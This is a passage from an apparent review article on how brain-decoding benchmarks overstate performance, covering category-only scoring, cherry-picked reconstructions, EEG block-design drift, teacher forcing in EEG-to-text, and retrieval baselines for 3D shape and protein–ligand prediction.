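Gifford and colleagues also ran a test with ordinary photographs, which avoids most of these objections. They sorted the NSD images into 15 groups by brain response, removed the group farthest from the others, and trained an encoding model on the rest. They tested it on 284 photographs from the removed group, which participants had seen with the same task, timing and screen position as the training photographs. The model still predicted responses to these photographs less accurately than responses to photographs from the familiar groups, but more accurately than responses to the synthetic images. The order was the same when they chose the unfamiliar photographs by network features instead of brain responses, so it did not depend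 on picking photographs with unusual scans.

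## How much of the score comes from the metric and the generator?

A decoder that recovered only the category of each photograph could score almost 99% on pairwise identification, the measure used in most published comparisons. An image generator can produce convincing matches from meaningless brain data if researchers keep the best of several attempts. To find out how much of a score comes from the brain data, researchers need to know what the same system would score without useful brain data and with perfect predictions.

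### What a decoder scores if it knows only the category

Shirakawa and colleagues worked out the expected pairwise identification score of a decoder that recovers the category and nothing else. Suppose the test set has *k* categories of equal size. If the other item in a comparison shares the target's category, the decoder cannot tell the two apart and wins half the time. If it comes from a different category, the decoder wins with probability *q*, which lies between 0.5 and 1. In a large test set, the other item shares the target's category with probability 1/*k*, so the expected score is

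0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*q*

A decoder that perfectly separates two categories, such as animals and vehicles, has *k* = 2 and *q* = 1, and scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 75%. With 40 categories and *q* = 1, the score is 0.0125 + 0.975 = 98.75%.

The formula slightly simplifies a real test set. An image is never compared with itself, so among *n* images the exact share of same-category rivals is (*n*/*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For 982 photographs in 40 categories, this raises the score only to 98.80%. Unequal categories matter more, because a photograph from a large category has more same-category rivals. If five of the 40 categories held half the photographs and the other 35 shared the rest equally, the score would drop to about 97.1%.

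The CLIP and Inception scores in the earlier table of NSD results range from 82.1% to 97.5%. All are between 75% and 98.75%, so a decoder that recovered only the image's category could have produced any of them. For example, to match MindEye2's CLIP score of 93.0%, it would need to get 94.1% of comparisons between images from different categories right, assuming 40 categories of equal size.

But a decoder that recovered much more than the category could get the same scores. Let *p* be the share of comparisons a decoder wins within a category, so that the expected score becomes

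*p*/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*q*

With 40 categories, raising *p* from 0.5 (pure guessing) to 1 (perfect discrimination) adds only 1.25 percentage points to the pairwise identification score. The score therefore barely distinguishes a decoder that recovers only the category "giraffe" from one that recovers the specific giraffe. For example, MindEye's CLIP score falls in the range expected from category information alone, even though its retrieval results show that it recovers more than the category.

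A longer list of candidates helps only if the target's category does not reveal the answer. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) suppose that a genuine reconstruction identifies the right image among 100 candidates 90% of the time, and a spurious one 1% of the time. A correct choice would be 90 times as likely from a genuine reconstruction as from a spurious one. If the 100 candidates covered 40 categories, however, a decoder that recovered only the category would be right 40% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 2.25. They recommend drawing the wrong answers from the target's own category, which would reduce that decoder's success rate to 1%.

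The score also depends on the features used for the comparison. In figures compiled by Zhang and colleagues, human raters matched iCNN's reconstructions of imagined shapes and scenes to the right picture about 68% of the time, while an automated comparison with CLIP features was right 41.7% of the time. Chance was 50% in both tests.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

In the study that introduced StableDiffusionReconstruction, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and presented the one most similar to the original, according to several image-recognition networks. This selection requires the original, so it could not work for an image that only the participant had seen.

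Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much the selection alone could achieve. They put the NSD test scans in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel, and shuffled every column independently. Each voxel kept the same set of values, but a row no longer held the response to any one photograph. They then fed the rows to the trained translators, generated five pictures for each row and kept the best.

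In one version of the test, only the features for layout and colour came from shuffled data. The text features still came from real scans, so they could have carried information about what the photograph showed. In the other version, both kinds of features came from shuffled data. Shirakawa and colleagues obtained convincing matches to the test photographs in both versions.

They attribute this to output dimension collapse, which keeps the translator's predictions close to its training categories even when the input is meaningless. The test photographs come from the same categories, so some of the resulting pictures will resemble their targets by chance, and these are the ones selected.

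An idealised count shows how quickly the luck adds up. Suppose there are 40 equally common categories, and each generated picture shows one of them at random. A single picture has a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of showing the right category. The chance that at least one of *m* pictures does so is

1 − (39/40)<sup>*m*</sup>

If each generated picture independently has a 2.5% chance of matching the test photograph, the chance that at least one of five matches is 11.9%. Over 982 test photographs, generating five pictures for each instead of one would raise the expected number of photographs with a match from about 25 to 117, more than enough to fill a page with good examples. With 28 pictures per photograph, a match would be more likely than not.

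The count assumes that the attempts are independent. Five pictures made from the same predicted features will tend to show similar things, so the real gain in matching categories may be smaller. But selecting by visual similarity also gives the researcher the best of five layouts. Shirakawa and colleagues supported their claim with examples, which show that selection can produce convincing pictures from noise but not how often it does.

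Brain-Diffuser did not pick the best match, and a later report, apparently by Takagi and Nishimoto, showed three of five pictures chosen at random. MindEye and NeuroAdapter choose the picture that best fits the brain data, which is a legitimate part of decoding because it does not require the original photograph. If the scans were shuffled, this rule would select the picture that best fitted the shuffled data and would be no more likely to select the right one.

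Reporting is also uneven in mental imagery research. Zhang and colleagues checked whether six image-reconstruction studies stated how many pictures they generated and how they chose among them. Three did so fully, two did so partly, and one, by Koide-Majima and colleagues, did not.

### What the generator can do with perfect features

If a reconstruction is wrong, the translator may have predicted the wrong features, or the generator may have been unable to produce the image even from correct features. To separate these causes, Shirakawa and colleagues ran a recovery check. They computed the true features of a target image and gave those to the generator in place of features predicted from brain data.

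The iCNN pictures closely resembled the targets. The two text-guided methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, produced pictures with similar subject matter but no close resemblance to the targets, so even a perfect translator would not have made either one an accurate reconstruction system.

The team then tested Brain-Diffuser's features separately. Pictures made from the VDVAE features, which supply the rough draft, were very similar to the targets. VDVAE is a network trained to compress and restore images. Pictures made from the CLIP features differed significantly from the targets. Brain-Diffuser therefore starts with features that could preserve the layout, then redraws the draft using features from which its diffusion model cannot recover the image.

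VGG19, the network behind iCNN, retains more image detail than one might expect from a network trained to name objects. By adjusting pixels until the network responded as it had to the original image, the team could recover images reasonably well from layers as deep as about the 11th of 19. Adding Deep Image Prior, the untrained network described earlier, extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. That generator adds knowledge of what photographs usually look like, so some details in even a successful recovery may not have come from the features.

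MindEye2's retrained generator produced pictures nearly identical to the originals when given their true CLIP image features. This is a counterexample to Shirakawa and colleagues' conclusion that high-level features such as CLIP's are a poor choice for reconstruction, though their earlier objection to text features still stands. Much of the loss in the older systems must therefore come from how their generators used CLIP or from which CLIP features they were given.

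A good result on the recovery check is necessary for accurate reconstruction but far from sufficient, because it shows only that the image can be recovered from its features. The check does not test whether those features can be predicted from a brain scan.

### How few numbers from the brain are enough

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a system's pictures deteriorate when less information from the brain can reach the generator. Its bottleneck reduces the roughly 14,000 voxels in visual cortex to a short list of numbers, each a weighted sum of voxel values, and the system has to predict all its image and text features from that list. The team trained the bottleneck together with the rest of the translator, so it learned to keep the most useful information.

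They also measured a random baseline and a ceiling for each system. For the baseline, they trained and ran the system on random numbers instead of brain data, which shows what the generator produces with only general information about the dataset. For the ceiling, they used the true features, as in the recovery check. The table gives their results for Brain-Diffuser. Higher scores are better on every measure.

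| Measure | Random baseline | Ceiling | Share of full performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Fifty numbers were enough to achieve most of the performance on every measure, and StableDiffusionReconstruction showed a similar trend. The 50 numbers were partly redundant, with about 16 dimensions accounting for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original scans. Mayo and colleagues conclude that these systems use little of the brain recording and that the generator supplies many of the details.

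The percentages may understate the loss. They appear to be ratios of raw scores, which include the similarity that the random baseline already achieves. Suppose the full system had a CLIP similarity of 0.70. Keeping 95% of that would give 0.665, but the gain over the baseline of 0.48 would fall from 0.22 to 0.185, which is only 84% of what the brain data had added.

Fifty numbers can also hold far more than a category. Identifying one of 40 equally likely categories takes about 5.3 bits of information, and identifying one of 982 photographs takes about 10. Sixteen independent numbers could encode either, even if each were accurate only to "high" or "low", so a small bottleneck doesn't rule out recovering quite specific information.

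Small bottlenecks already conveyed most of the available information about brightness, contrast and edge strength, while decoding the main object's class needed larger ones. The weights were concentrated in early visual cortex, particularly the parts that represent peripheral vision. These findings do not fit a simple classification account either. At least in this version of Brain-Diffuser, the first few numbers in the bottleneck seem to encode the image's visual appearance more than its content.

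A bottleneck also can't show why a system uses so little of the information in the scans. The translator may be missing usable information, or the scans may contain only a few dimensions that anyone can decode reliably. Brain-Diffuser's translator must be missing some usable information, because MindEye identified photographs far more accurately from the same dataset.

The method also requires researchers to retrain a system for each bottleneck size, and its results are hard to interpret when the full system scores only slightly above its random baseline.

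### Later tests with bottlenecks and controls

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the bottleneck test to their own system, MoRE-Brain, and to two others, MindEye2 and MindBridge. As the bottleneck narrowed, MoRE-Brain's scores dropped noticeably on most measures, while the other two systems' scores dropped less. The researchers interpret MoRE-Brain's larger drop as a sign that it relies more on the brain data. The drop could also occur because its design, which sends different voxels to different specialised networks, works less well with a bottleneck.

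When Wei and colleagues gave MindEye2 random numbers in place of a scan, the CLIP features it predicted still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features. The similarity hardly changed with the size of the bottleneck. They suggest that MindEye2 has learned to produce features of a plausible picture whatever the input.

A high baseline could also come from the features themselves. Suppose every photograph's features have a shared part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles. Any two photographs then have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even if they show unrelated things. A system that ignored the brain data and always predicted the shared part would score 0.89. Raw similarity is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, although this does not explain why MindEye2's similarity did not rise when more brain data got through.

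Some teams now publish such controls with their results. For the AVID imagery dataset, Shen and colleagues found that captions decoded from real scans scored better on all four measures than captions from two controls that lacked useful brain data. They also shuffled scans to test whether their image reconstructions depended on pairing each scan with the right target.

### The dispute over imagined pictures

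The best-documented dispute over selection and scoring concerns a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, who reconstructed pictures that people imagined. They used the Deeprecon recordings and extended iCNN, mainly by adding CLIP features and a sampling step they described as Bayesian. For imagined natural images, they reported 75.6% on pairwise identification, against 50.4% for their own rerun of iCNN. The Mainichi, a Japanese newspaper, called the result a "record 75% accuracy".

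In their 2025 reanalysis, Shirakawa and colleagues ran the released code once for each target, to avoid choosing among attempts. The original paper's main figures showed reconstructions from only one of the three participants, while those from the other two were in the supplement and looked worse. When the team reconstructed targets missing from the original paper, the results were poorer even for the featured participant. Repeated runs on the same data gave visibly different pictures and did not consistently match the quality of the published examples. The team suspects that the original researchers selected their best attempts, but has no direct evidence of how they chose the published examples.

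A second criticism is that the scoring was circular. The algorithm adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from the brain, and the study then used the same features to judge whether the picture resembled its target. In the reanalysis, pictures made from predicted CLIP features alone looked very different from the targets and scored close to chance on pixel correlation, but they scored about 75% when compared using CLIP features.

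That 75% probably reflects some real information from the brain, because the CLIP features came from scans. But it measures how well the translator predicted those features, which researchers could have checked without generating a picture. We can learn almost nothing from it about whether the picture looks right.

The reanalysis also removed the two additions separately and together. Across the 25 targets, no version was consistently most similar to the originals on measures the algorithm had not optimised. The sampling step, which is meant to explore many plausible images, changed pixel values by an average of only 4.89 on a scale of 0 to 255. Larger random changes often made the images worse.

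The critics have a stake in this dispute because Kamitani's laboratory developed iCNN, the baseline that the 2024 study claimed to beat. In July 2026, Kamitani and Shirakawa disclosed that they had co-written the reanalysis and that it was a preprint still under review. The two sides also overlap, since Kei Majima co-wrote both the 2024 study and the original critique of NSD. Readers can check the circular scoring and the sampling step with the released code, but the suspicion that someone picked the best runs is harder to verify.

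### The baselines a score needs

To interpret a reconstruction score, readers need at least four other numbers, all computed with the same test images and metric. One is the score from shuffled brain data. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that this control must repeat the whole procedure, including any selection. If a team keeps the best of five reconstructions from real scans, it must also keep the best of five from shuffled ones. Otherwise, the improvement from selection will look like information from the brain.

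Shuffled scans contain no information about the category, so beating them shows only that a system recovered something. Zhang and colleagues propose a more revealing control, which swaps a scan for one recorded while the same person viewed or imagined a different picture from the same category. The drop in score is

Λ = (score with the right scan) − (score with the swapped scan)

Suppose a system scores 90% with the correct scan for each picture, 85% with scans for other pictures in the same category, and 50% with scans for pictures in other categories. Of the 40 points that depend on the brain data, only five depend on having the scan for that particular picture. A decoder that recovered only the category would score the same if the scan for one giraffe picture were replaced with the scan for another. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data, and a drop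 in score would not show which visual details the system had recovered.

Researchers can build a category-only baseline by training a classifier on the scans, giving the generator only the predicted label, and scoring the resulting pictures. This is a fairer comparison than the theoretical 98.75%, because a real classifier makes mistakes and a typical giraffe picture will not always be closest to the right photograph. If the full system scores no higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that it recovers detail beyond the category.

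The nearest-training-image baseline replaces each reconstruction with the training photograph whose features are closest to the predicted ones. On NSD, this baseline could score well because many test photographs have close matches in the training set. If the generated pictures do not score higher than these photographs, the comparison gives no evidence that the system can do more than retrieve similar training photographs.

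The last number is the ceiling from the recovery check. Together with the shuffled score, it shows how much of the available range a system has covered:

(score − shuffled baseline) / (ceiling − shuffled baseline)

A CLIP similarity of 0.68 would be only halfway between Brain-Diffuser's random-input baseline and its ceiling. Better predictions from brain activity could still improve the pictures when a large gap to the ceiling remains. If the score is already close to a low ceiling, only a different generator or different features would help.

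## Does the same problem appear in EEG, music and text decoding?

Some very high scores in EEG (scalp-recording) decoding came from when each recording was made, not from what the person saw. The evidence for this is stronger than for overlap in NSD, but the fault is different. Some EEG-to-text systems have another weakness. They receive the correct earlier words of each sentence during testing, and they score about as well on random noise as on real EEG. In music and texture reconstruction, overlap between training and test categories is so far only a risk that critics have raised.

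### Forty categories in forty blocks

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from about half a second of EEG. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, with at most 12 categories.

Their six participants viewed 2,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each category. The study used a block design, in which all 50 pictures of a category appeared in a row for half a second each, with ten seconds of blank screen between categories. The team put 80% of the pictures in the training set and split the rest between validation and testing. No picture was in both the training and test sets, but every test recording came from the same 25-second block as about 40 training recordings.

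EEG signals drift slowly, for example when the electrical properties of the skin change, so two recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. If all the panda images were shown in the third minute, a classifier could learn to recognise signals from that minute and label them "panda".

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, express this as a formula. Let *x* be a recording, *y* its category and *z* the block it came from. If the recording contains no information about the picture, then

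Pr(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> Pr(*y* | *z*) × Pr(*z* | *x*)

In a block design, each block contains one category, so Pr(*y* | *z*) is 1 for that category and 0 for the rest, and a classifier that identifies the block has also identified the category. If every block contained an even mixture of all 40 categories, Pr(*y* | *z*) would be 1/40 for every category, and a classifier that identified the block perfectly would be right only 2.5% of the time.

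### What happened when the pictures came in random order

Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), tested whether the original result depended on the blocks. According to an early version of the article, *Training on the test set?* (2018), the original network scored 93.7% on the original recordings with its released code, and a small convolutional network scored 97.4%. The team then cut each recording down to a single one-millisecond sample from a random moment while the picture was on the screen, and the original network still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture develops over hundreds of milliseconds, so one random instant should reveal very little about it.

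They also recorded EEG from six new people, who saw the same pictures both in blocks and in random order. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers on the unfiltered signal, as reported in *Confounds in the Data*, a 2022 follow-up by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues. SVM is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that here draws linear boundaries between categories. CNN is the small convolutional network, and EEG-ChannelNet is a newer network from the team behind the original study. The ranges cover the six new people.

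| Data | SVM | CNN | EEG-ChannelNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, training and testing on the same blocks | 94.4% | 96.7% | 65.0% |
| Original, training and testing on different people | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| New, pictures in blocks | 99.9–100% | 72.3–99.5% | 89.9–98.5% |
| New, pictures in random order | 2.5–3.6% | 2.2–3.6% | 2.0–2.5% |
| New, random order with false labels | 99.8–100% | 94.5–100% | 79.8–99.4% |

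The last row is the most informative. The researchers took the recordings in which pictures appeared in random order and gave all 50 pictures in each block the same made-up label, whatever they showed. Nothing about the pictures could predict these labels, so the classifiers, which learned them almost perfectly, must have been recognising the block.

Training and testing on separate blocks did not always solve the problem. Five people saw the block version twice with the categories in the same order. When the SVM was trained on one run and tested on the other, its accuracy was as high as 40.5% for one person. One participant completed a third run with the categories in a different order, and accuracy fell to about chance when training and testing were split between that run and another. A classifier can therefore predict the category from the time since the start of the experiment, even when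 the training and test recordings are from different runs.

### The reply from the original team

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded part of the criticism. The original article had described filtering out slow signals, but the team had used unfiltered data, which inflated the accuracy. When they kept only fast activity, between 55 and 95 cycles a second, the original network's accuracy fell to 21.8%, while EEG-ChannelNet reached 48.8%. They argued that such fast activity was unlikely to reflect slow drift.

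They supported this with recordings from the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relied on drift should often assign a blank-screen recording to the category shown just before or after it. With the fast activity, four networks did so 4.5% to 8.1% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

Palazzo and colleagues also blamed Li and colleagues' procedure for the drift. The new participants had watched pictures for more than 23 minutes with no reported break, whereas the original sessions lasted about four minutes. Bored participants might stop attending to the pictures, leaving mostly drift in the recordings. The original study had also trained on all its participants together, which Palazzo and colleagues argued makes it harder for a classifier to exploit one person's drift.

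These are reasonable objections to treating the near-perfect scores on false labels as a measure of drift in the original data, but they do not show that the remaining 48.8% came from the pictures. Filtering removes slow waves but not slow changes in the strength of fast ones. For example, if a person gradually tensed their forehead, fast activity could be stronger in the eighth minute than in the third. The blank-screen test is also indirect, because a classifier trained on responses to pictures may behave unpredictably without one, even if it depends on drift.

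In Palazzo and colleagues' own data, drift appears to have had a substantial effect in at least one case. They trained Li and colleagues' small network separately on each person, and it scored 33.5% on the block design and 19.6% on randomly ordered pictures with false labels. Chance was 2.5%, so drift alone could produce more than half of the network's above-chance accuracy on the block design. This comparison may exaggerate drift's share, because the random-order session lasted 11.5 minutes, giving the signal longer to drift. With correct labels and random order, none of the four networks they tested scored above about 3%.

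Neither side had decoded the 40 categories from randomly ordered pictures. Li and colleagues showed that the original accuracy was not valid evidence of visual decoding. EEG may still contain information about what a person sees, and the above-chance scores on THINGS-EEG2 suggest that it does.

### Forty thousand trials and ten watermelons

The failure with random order might have been caused by too little data. To address this, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues showed one person 40,000 pictures in random order, 1,000 from each category, over ten sessions (*Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, 2021). Each picture appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause. The researchers checked that a clear brain response followed the pictures in every run, which partly answers the concern about inattention, although each run still lasted 20 minutes.

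The best of eight classifiers scored 7.0%, where chance was 2.5%. The original network scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%. Accuracy stopped improving after about half the data, so more recordings of the same kind would probably not have helped these classifiers much. The task was easier with fewer categories, and the SVM separated the easiest pair with 70.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. These results come from one person and single viewings of each picture, so they don't rule out better results from averaging repeated viewings.

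*Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs* (Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind, 2023) continued the dispute by testing a later claim on a large dataset without the block problem.

Xu and colleagues fitted EEG caps to ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They then cut the recordings into 40 blocks of 50 half-second pieces and labelled them as if they were responses to Spampinato and colleagues' pictures. A small network identified the "category" 88.8% of the time. It scored 69.8% on EEG from people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the pictures.

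The researchers found the same effect when they arranged the data like two other datasets, one for recognising emotions and one for identifying which speaker a person is listening to. Several blocks shared a label in those arrangements, so the researchers could keep whole blocks out of training. When they did, accuracy fell to chance. This correction is impossible for the 40-category design because each person saw only one block per category.

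The watermelon recordings show that drift alone can produce a high score, but they cannot show how much it contributed to any particular human result, since a person's recording may contain both drift and a response to the picture.

### Two faults with different remedies

Several teams trained image generators on the 40-category dataset. In these systems, one network learned to identify the category from the EEG, and a generator turned that network's output into a picture. Li and colleagues argue that the output contained little beyond the category, so the generator had to fill in everything else. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect a similar problem in systems trained on NSD. In the EEG systems, even the category information may have come from drift.

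Li and colleagues also examined the published pictures from ThoughtViz, a generator that used a different EEG dataset. Almost all of them were nearly exact copies of ImageNet photographs, including the backgrounds, though some were mirrored. A generator that had only learned what a category looks like would have produced new examples of it. Without the system's code, the researchers could not determine why it produced copies.

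Leakage through recording time is a flaw in the brain data, unlike category overlap, which is a property of the pictures. It most closely resembles the problem in the film dataset, where neighbouring frames were split between training and test, except that here the neighbours are pieces of brain recording. Showing the pictures in random order removes most of this leakage but leaves category overlap unchanged. NSD mixes pictures of different subjects within each session, so block leakage can't explain its scores, though having training and test photographs in the same sessions did slightly raise the encoding scores described earlier.

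Holding out whole categories does not solve the timing problem either. Xu and colleagues describe a study that trained on 34 of the 40 EEG categories and found that recordings for the other six formed separate groups. Each of those six categories had its own block, so drift alone could have separated them, even if the model had not generalised to new categories.

The timing problem is common. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classified EEG data. About a third seemed free of it, another third seemed to have it, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. In about a dozen cases, the original researchers had designed their experiment carefully, but later researchers introduced the leakage when they split the shared recordings.

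### Reading sentences from EEG

EEG-to-text systems try to recover the sentence a person is reading. A typical system converts the EEG into features for a pretrained language model, which writes the sentence one word at a time. Language models are good at predicting the next word from the previous ones, so a fluent sentence is poor evidence of brain decoding, as is a sharp picture from a diffusion model.

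The usual way of testing made this worse. It used teacher forcing, which gives the system the correct previous word at each step, even if the system predicted a different one. This is normal in training, where it makes learning more stable, but in testing it reveals much of the answer. Suppose a language model guesses the next word correctly 40% of the time when it is given the correct words so far. It would get about eight words right in a 20-word sentence without any brain data. If it had to continue from its own predictions instead, its chance of getting the first five words right would be 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%.

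Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained models of a widely used design on either EEG or random noise, then tested each on both, with and without teacher forcing. According to the review *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), models trained and tested on noise performed about as well as those trained and tested on EEG. The scores therefore gave no evidence that the models had decoded anything from brain activity. A better model might still find language information in the same recordings.

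If a model trained on EEG does equally well when tested on noise, it is ignoring its input. Training a model on noise shows how much it can learn from the training sentences alone, including their usual length, subject and wording.

Another problem would arise if the same sentences appeared in both the training and test sets, which could happen if several people read the same sentences and researchers split the data by person. The model could memorise the sentences and use the EEG only to choose among them, which would be classification rather than open-ended decoding. A noise baseline would not fully reveal this, because real EEG might help the model choose the right memorised sentence, while noise could not. Even drift in the EEG signal might help if everyone read the sentences in the same order. Researchers therefore need to keep each sentence in only one of the two sets, as well as test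 on noise.

The 2025 review recommends noise baselines, tests with and without teacher forcing, and tests that switch between EEG and noise. But *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several leading systems, including DeWave, still depend on teacher forcing and produce nothing useful without it. The DeWave paper states that it tests with teacher forcing, which turns the task into choosing each word when the previous one is known.

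The 2026 study introduces a benchmark in which participants repeatedly read and then recalled texts, one set four times over the first four days and another set 16 times over the next four days. The repetition lets researchers average out noise, and they can train a model on one day's recordings and test it on another's. But if the same text appeared in both the training and test data, the model could again succeed by recognising a memorised sentence.

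### Music and textures

Critics have also raised category overlap as a risk in reconstructing music from fMRI and visual textures from EEG. The music work uses 540 pieces from 10 genres, with the same genres in training and testing. The texture work uses 191 image patches from 21 textures.

The pairwise identification formula shows why the small number of categories matters. A decoder that recovered only the genre, and always did so correctly, would score

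0.5/10 + 9/10 = 95%

if the genres were equally common. With 21 equally common textures, the figure would be 97.6%. A high pairwise score would therefore not show that a system had recovered the melody of a piece or the details of a patch. Textures carry a further risk, because there are only about nine patches per texture and patches of the same texture can look almost identical.

The critics have not shown that overlap caused the published results in either case. A system might recover tempo or instruments as well as genre. To test this, researchers could leave one genre or texture out of training at a time, or have the system choose between pieces from the same genre.

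### Many studies of the same 92 pictures

A field can also overfit to one dataset, even if every study keeps its training and test data separate. Grootswagers and Robinson (2021), in *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, found that more than 35 publications had reused the same 92 object pictures or the accompanying brain recordings. The pictures came from an influential 2008 comparison of human and monkey brains, and a 2014 study added a second kind of brain recording.

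The set has flaws that repeated analysis cannot correct. One picture in the "human body" category shows only hair. Many pictures of living things contain faces, so they look more alike than the pictures of lifeless objects. Studies using this set often find that the brain distinguishes strongly between living and lifeless things. Grootswagers and Robinson point out that the distinction is weaker in studies that control for visual similarity, so part of it may come from how alike the pictures look.

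Reusing one set of recordings also favours methods that happen to suit it. Suppose 20 teams test equally good methods on the same data, and each score varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best score will be about 1.9 points above the true value on average. If journals mostly publish positive results, readers will see the winner more often than the other 19, and its advantage will tend to disappear on new data.

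Grootswagers and Robinson support data sharing and do not dispute the individual findings. They make an exception for benchmarks, because researchers need a common dataset to compare models fairly, but they consider the 92 pictures unsuitable as the only benchmark. For image reconstruction, NSD's shared photographs serve as the common dataset. But a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on other tests, as MindEye2's chance-level score on imagined shapes showed.

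## Does the same problem appear in other generative benchmarks?

In 2019, three leading neural networks for predicting an object's 3D shape from one picture scored lower on average than a program that looked up a similar shape in the training set. Models that predict how a drug binds to a protein do far better on cases that resemble their training data. Near-duplicates in image and language benchmarks have often raised scores by only a few percentage points, but one image model lost more than half its accuracy on drawings when researchers removed drawings from its training data.

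### Looking up a 3D shape instead of reconstructing it

A picture of a chair does not show the back of the chair, so a network that predicts the whole shape has to infer the hidden parts from other chairs. *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter et al., 2019) tested whether such networks also work out the visible parts from cues like shading and perspective, or only recognise the type of object and produce a typical example. Critics of brain decoding ask almost the same question about images reconstructed from brain activity.

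The team used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D computer models, and randomly assigned 70% of the shapes in each of its 55 classes to training, 20% to testing and the rest to validation. They rendered each shape from five viewpoints and tested three networks: AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks.

They compared these with two baselines that could not reconstruct anything. The clustering baseline sorted the training shapes into 500 groups and averaged each group. An image classifier then assigned each test picture to a group, and the baseline returned that group's average shape. The retrieval baseline learned to match pictures to shapes and returned an existing training shape.

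The score was intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two shapes share divided by the volume that either one fills:

IoU = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G* ∪ *R*|

where *G* is the true shape and *R* the predicted one. The retrieval baseline had the highest mean and median scores, and it did best in 30 of the 55 classes. The clustering baseline beat AtlasNet and OGN. For one motorcycle, the networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, clustering scored 0.46 and retrieval scored 0.57.

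For each test shape, the team also used the true answer to find the best-matching training shape. The match for the motorcycle scored 0.76, and on average these matches scored much higher than any of the other methods. A typical test object therefore had a very similar counterpart in the training set. Researchers could do the same calculation for NSD without brain data, by scoring the training photograph most similar to each test photograph as if it were a reconstruction.

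Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded that the networks were doing image classification. As further evidence, they reported that in most classes the networks' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the baselines. But methods with similar scores can make different errors. A network might get a chair's proportions right and its legs wrong, while retrieval does the reverse. The results show that the scores were not evidence of reconstruction, but the networks may still have been doing some.

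### A test that the category does not answer

Tatarchenko and colleagues blamed the benchmark for much of this. Most networks predicted every chair facing the same way, whatever the picture's viewpoint, which made it easy to recognise a chair and output a standard one. They recommended predicting the shape as seen from the camera, so that the right answer changes with the viewpoint. With this change, the retrieval baseline's score fell more than those of OGN and Matryoshka Networks, perhaps partly because the baseline had to treat every view of an object as a separate shape.

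They also recommended replacing IoU with the F-score, which compares surfaces. If *P* is the share of the predicted surface that lies within a small distance of the true surface, and *Q* is the share of the true surface that lies within that distance of the predicted one, then

*F* = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*)

Suppose the true shape is a solid cube 100 units wide, in a space 128 units wide, and the prediction is a cube with each face three units inside the true one. The IoU is 0.94³, or 0.83, because most of the volume overlaps. The F-score is zero at the recommended distance threshold of 1% of the width of the space, or 1.28 units, because the surfaces are at least three units apart everywhere.

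With both changes, retrieval was no longer clearly the best method. For chairs, Matryoshka Networks scored 0.27, retrieval 0.20 and the best-matching training shape 0.23. For aeroplanes, AtlasNet scored 0.39, retrieval 0.37 and the best-matching shape 0.45. The chair result suggests that at least one network could do more than look up a training shape, although the team chose the best match by IoU and another shape might have had a higher F-score. The original benchmark had not revealed this ability, which supports Kamitani and Shirakawa's advice to draw the wrong answers in brain-decoding tests from the target's own category.

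Tatarchenko and colleagues did not fix the dataset, in which a random split leaves similar shapes in both the training and test sets. Other researchers adopted the retrieval baseline. *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) used a version of it for a related task, completing a partial 3D scan. Retrieval had an average F-score of 0.44, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for two earlier networks. That task is easier to solve by reconstruction, because the input already contains part of the shape in 3D. Retrieval doesn't always outperform trained networks, so beating it is informative.

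### Drug binding and the value of a graded plot

Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

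For each test system, the team searched for the most similar training system. They calculated similarity as the shared fraction of the binding pocket times the overlap between the ligands in shape and chemical features. If 90% of the pocket matches but the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 45 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were, by a standard average, less than 2 ångströms from their true positions and the ligand's contacts with the protein were accurate.

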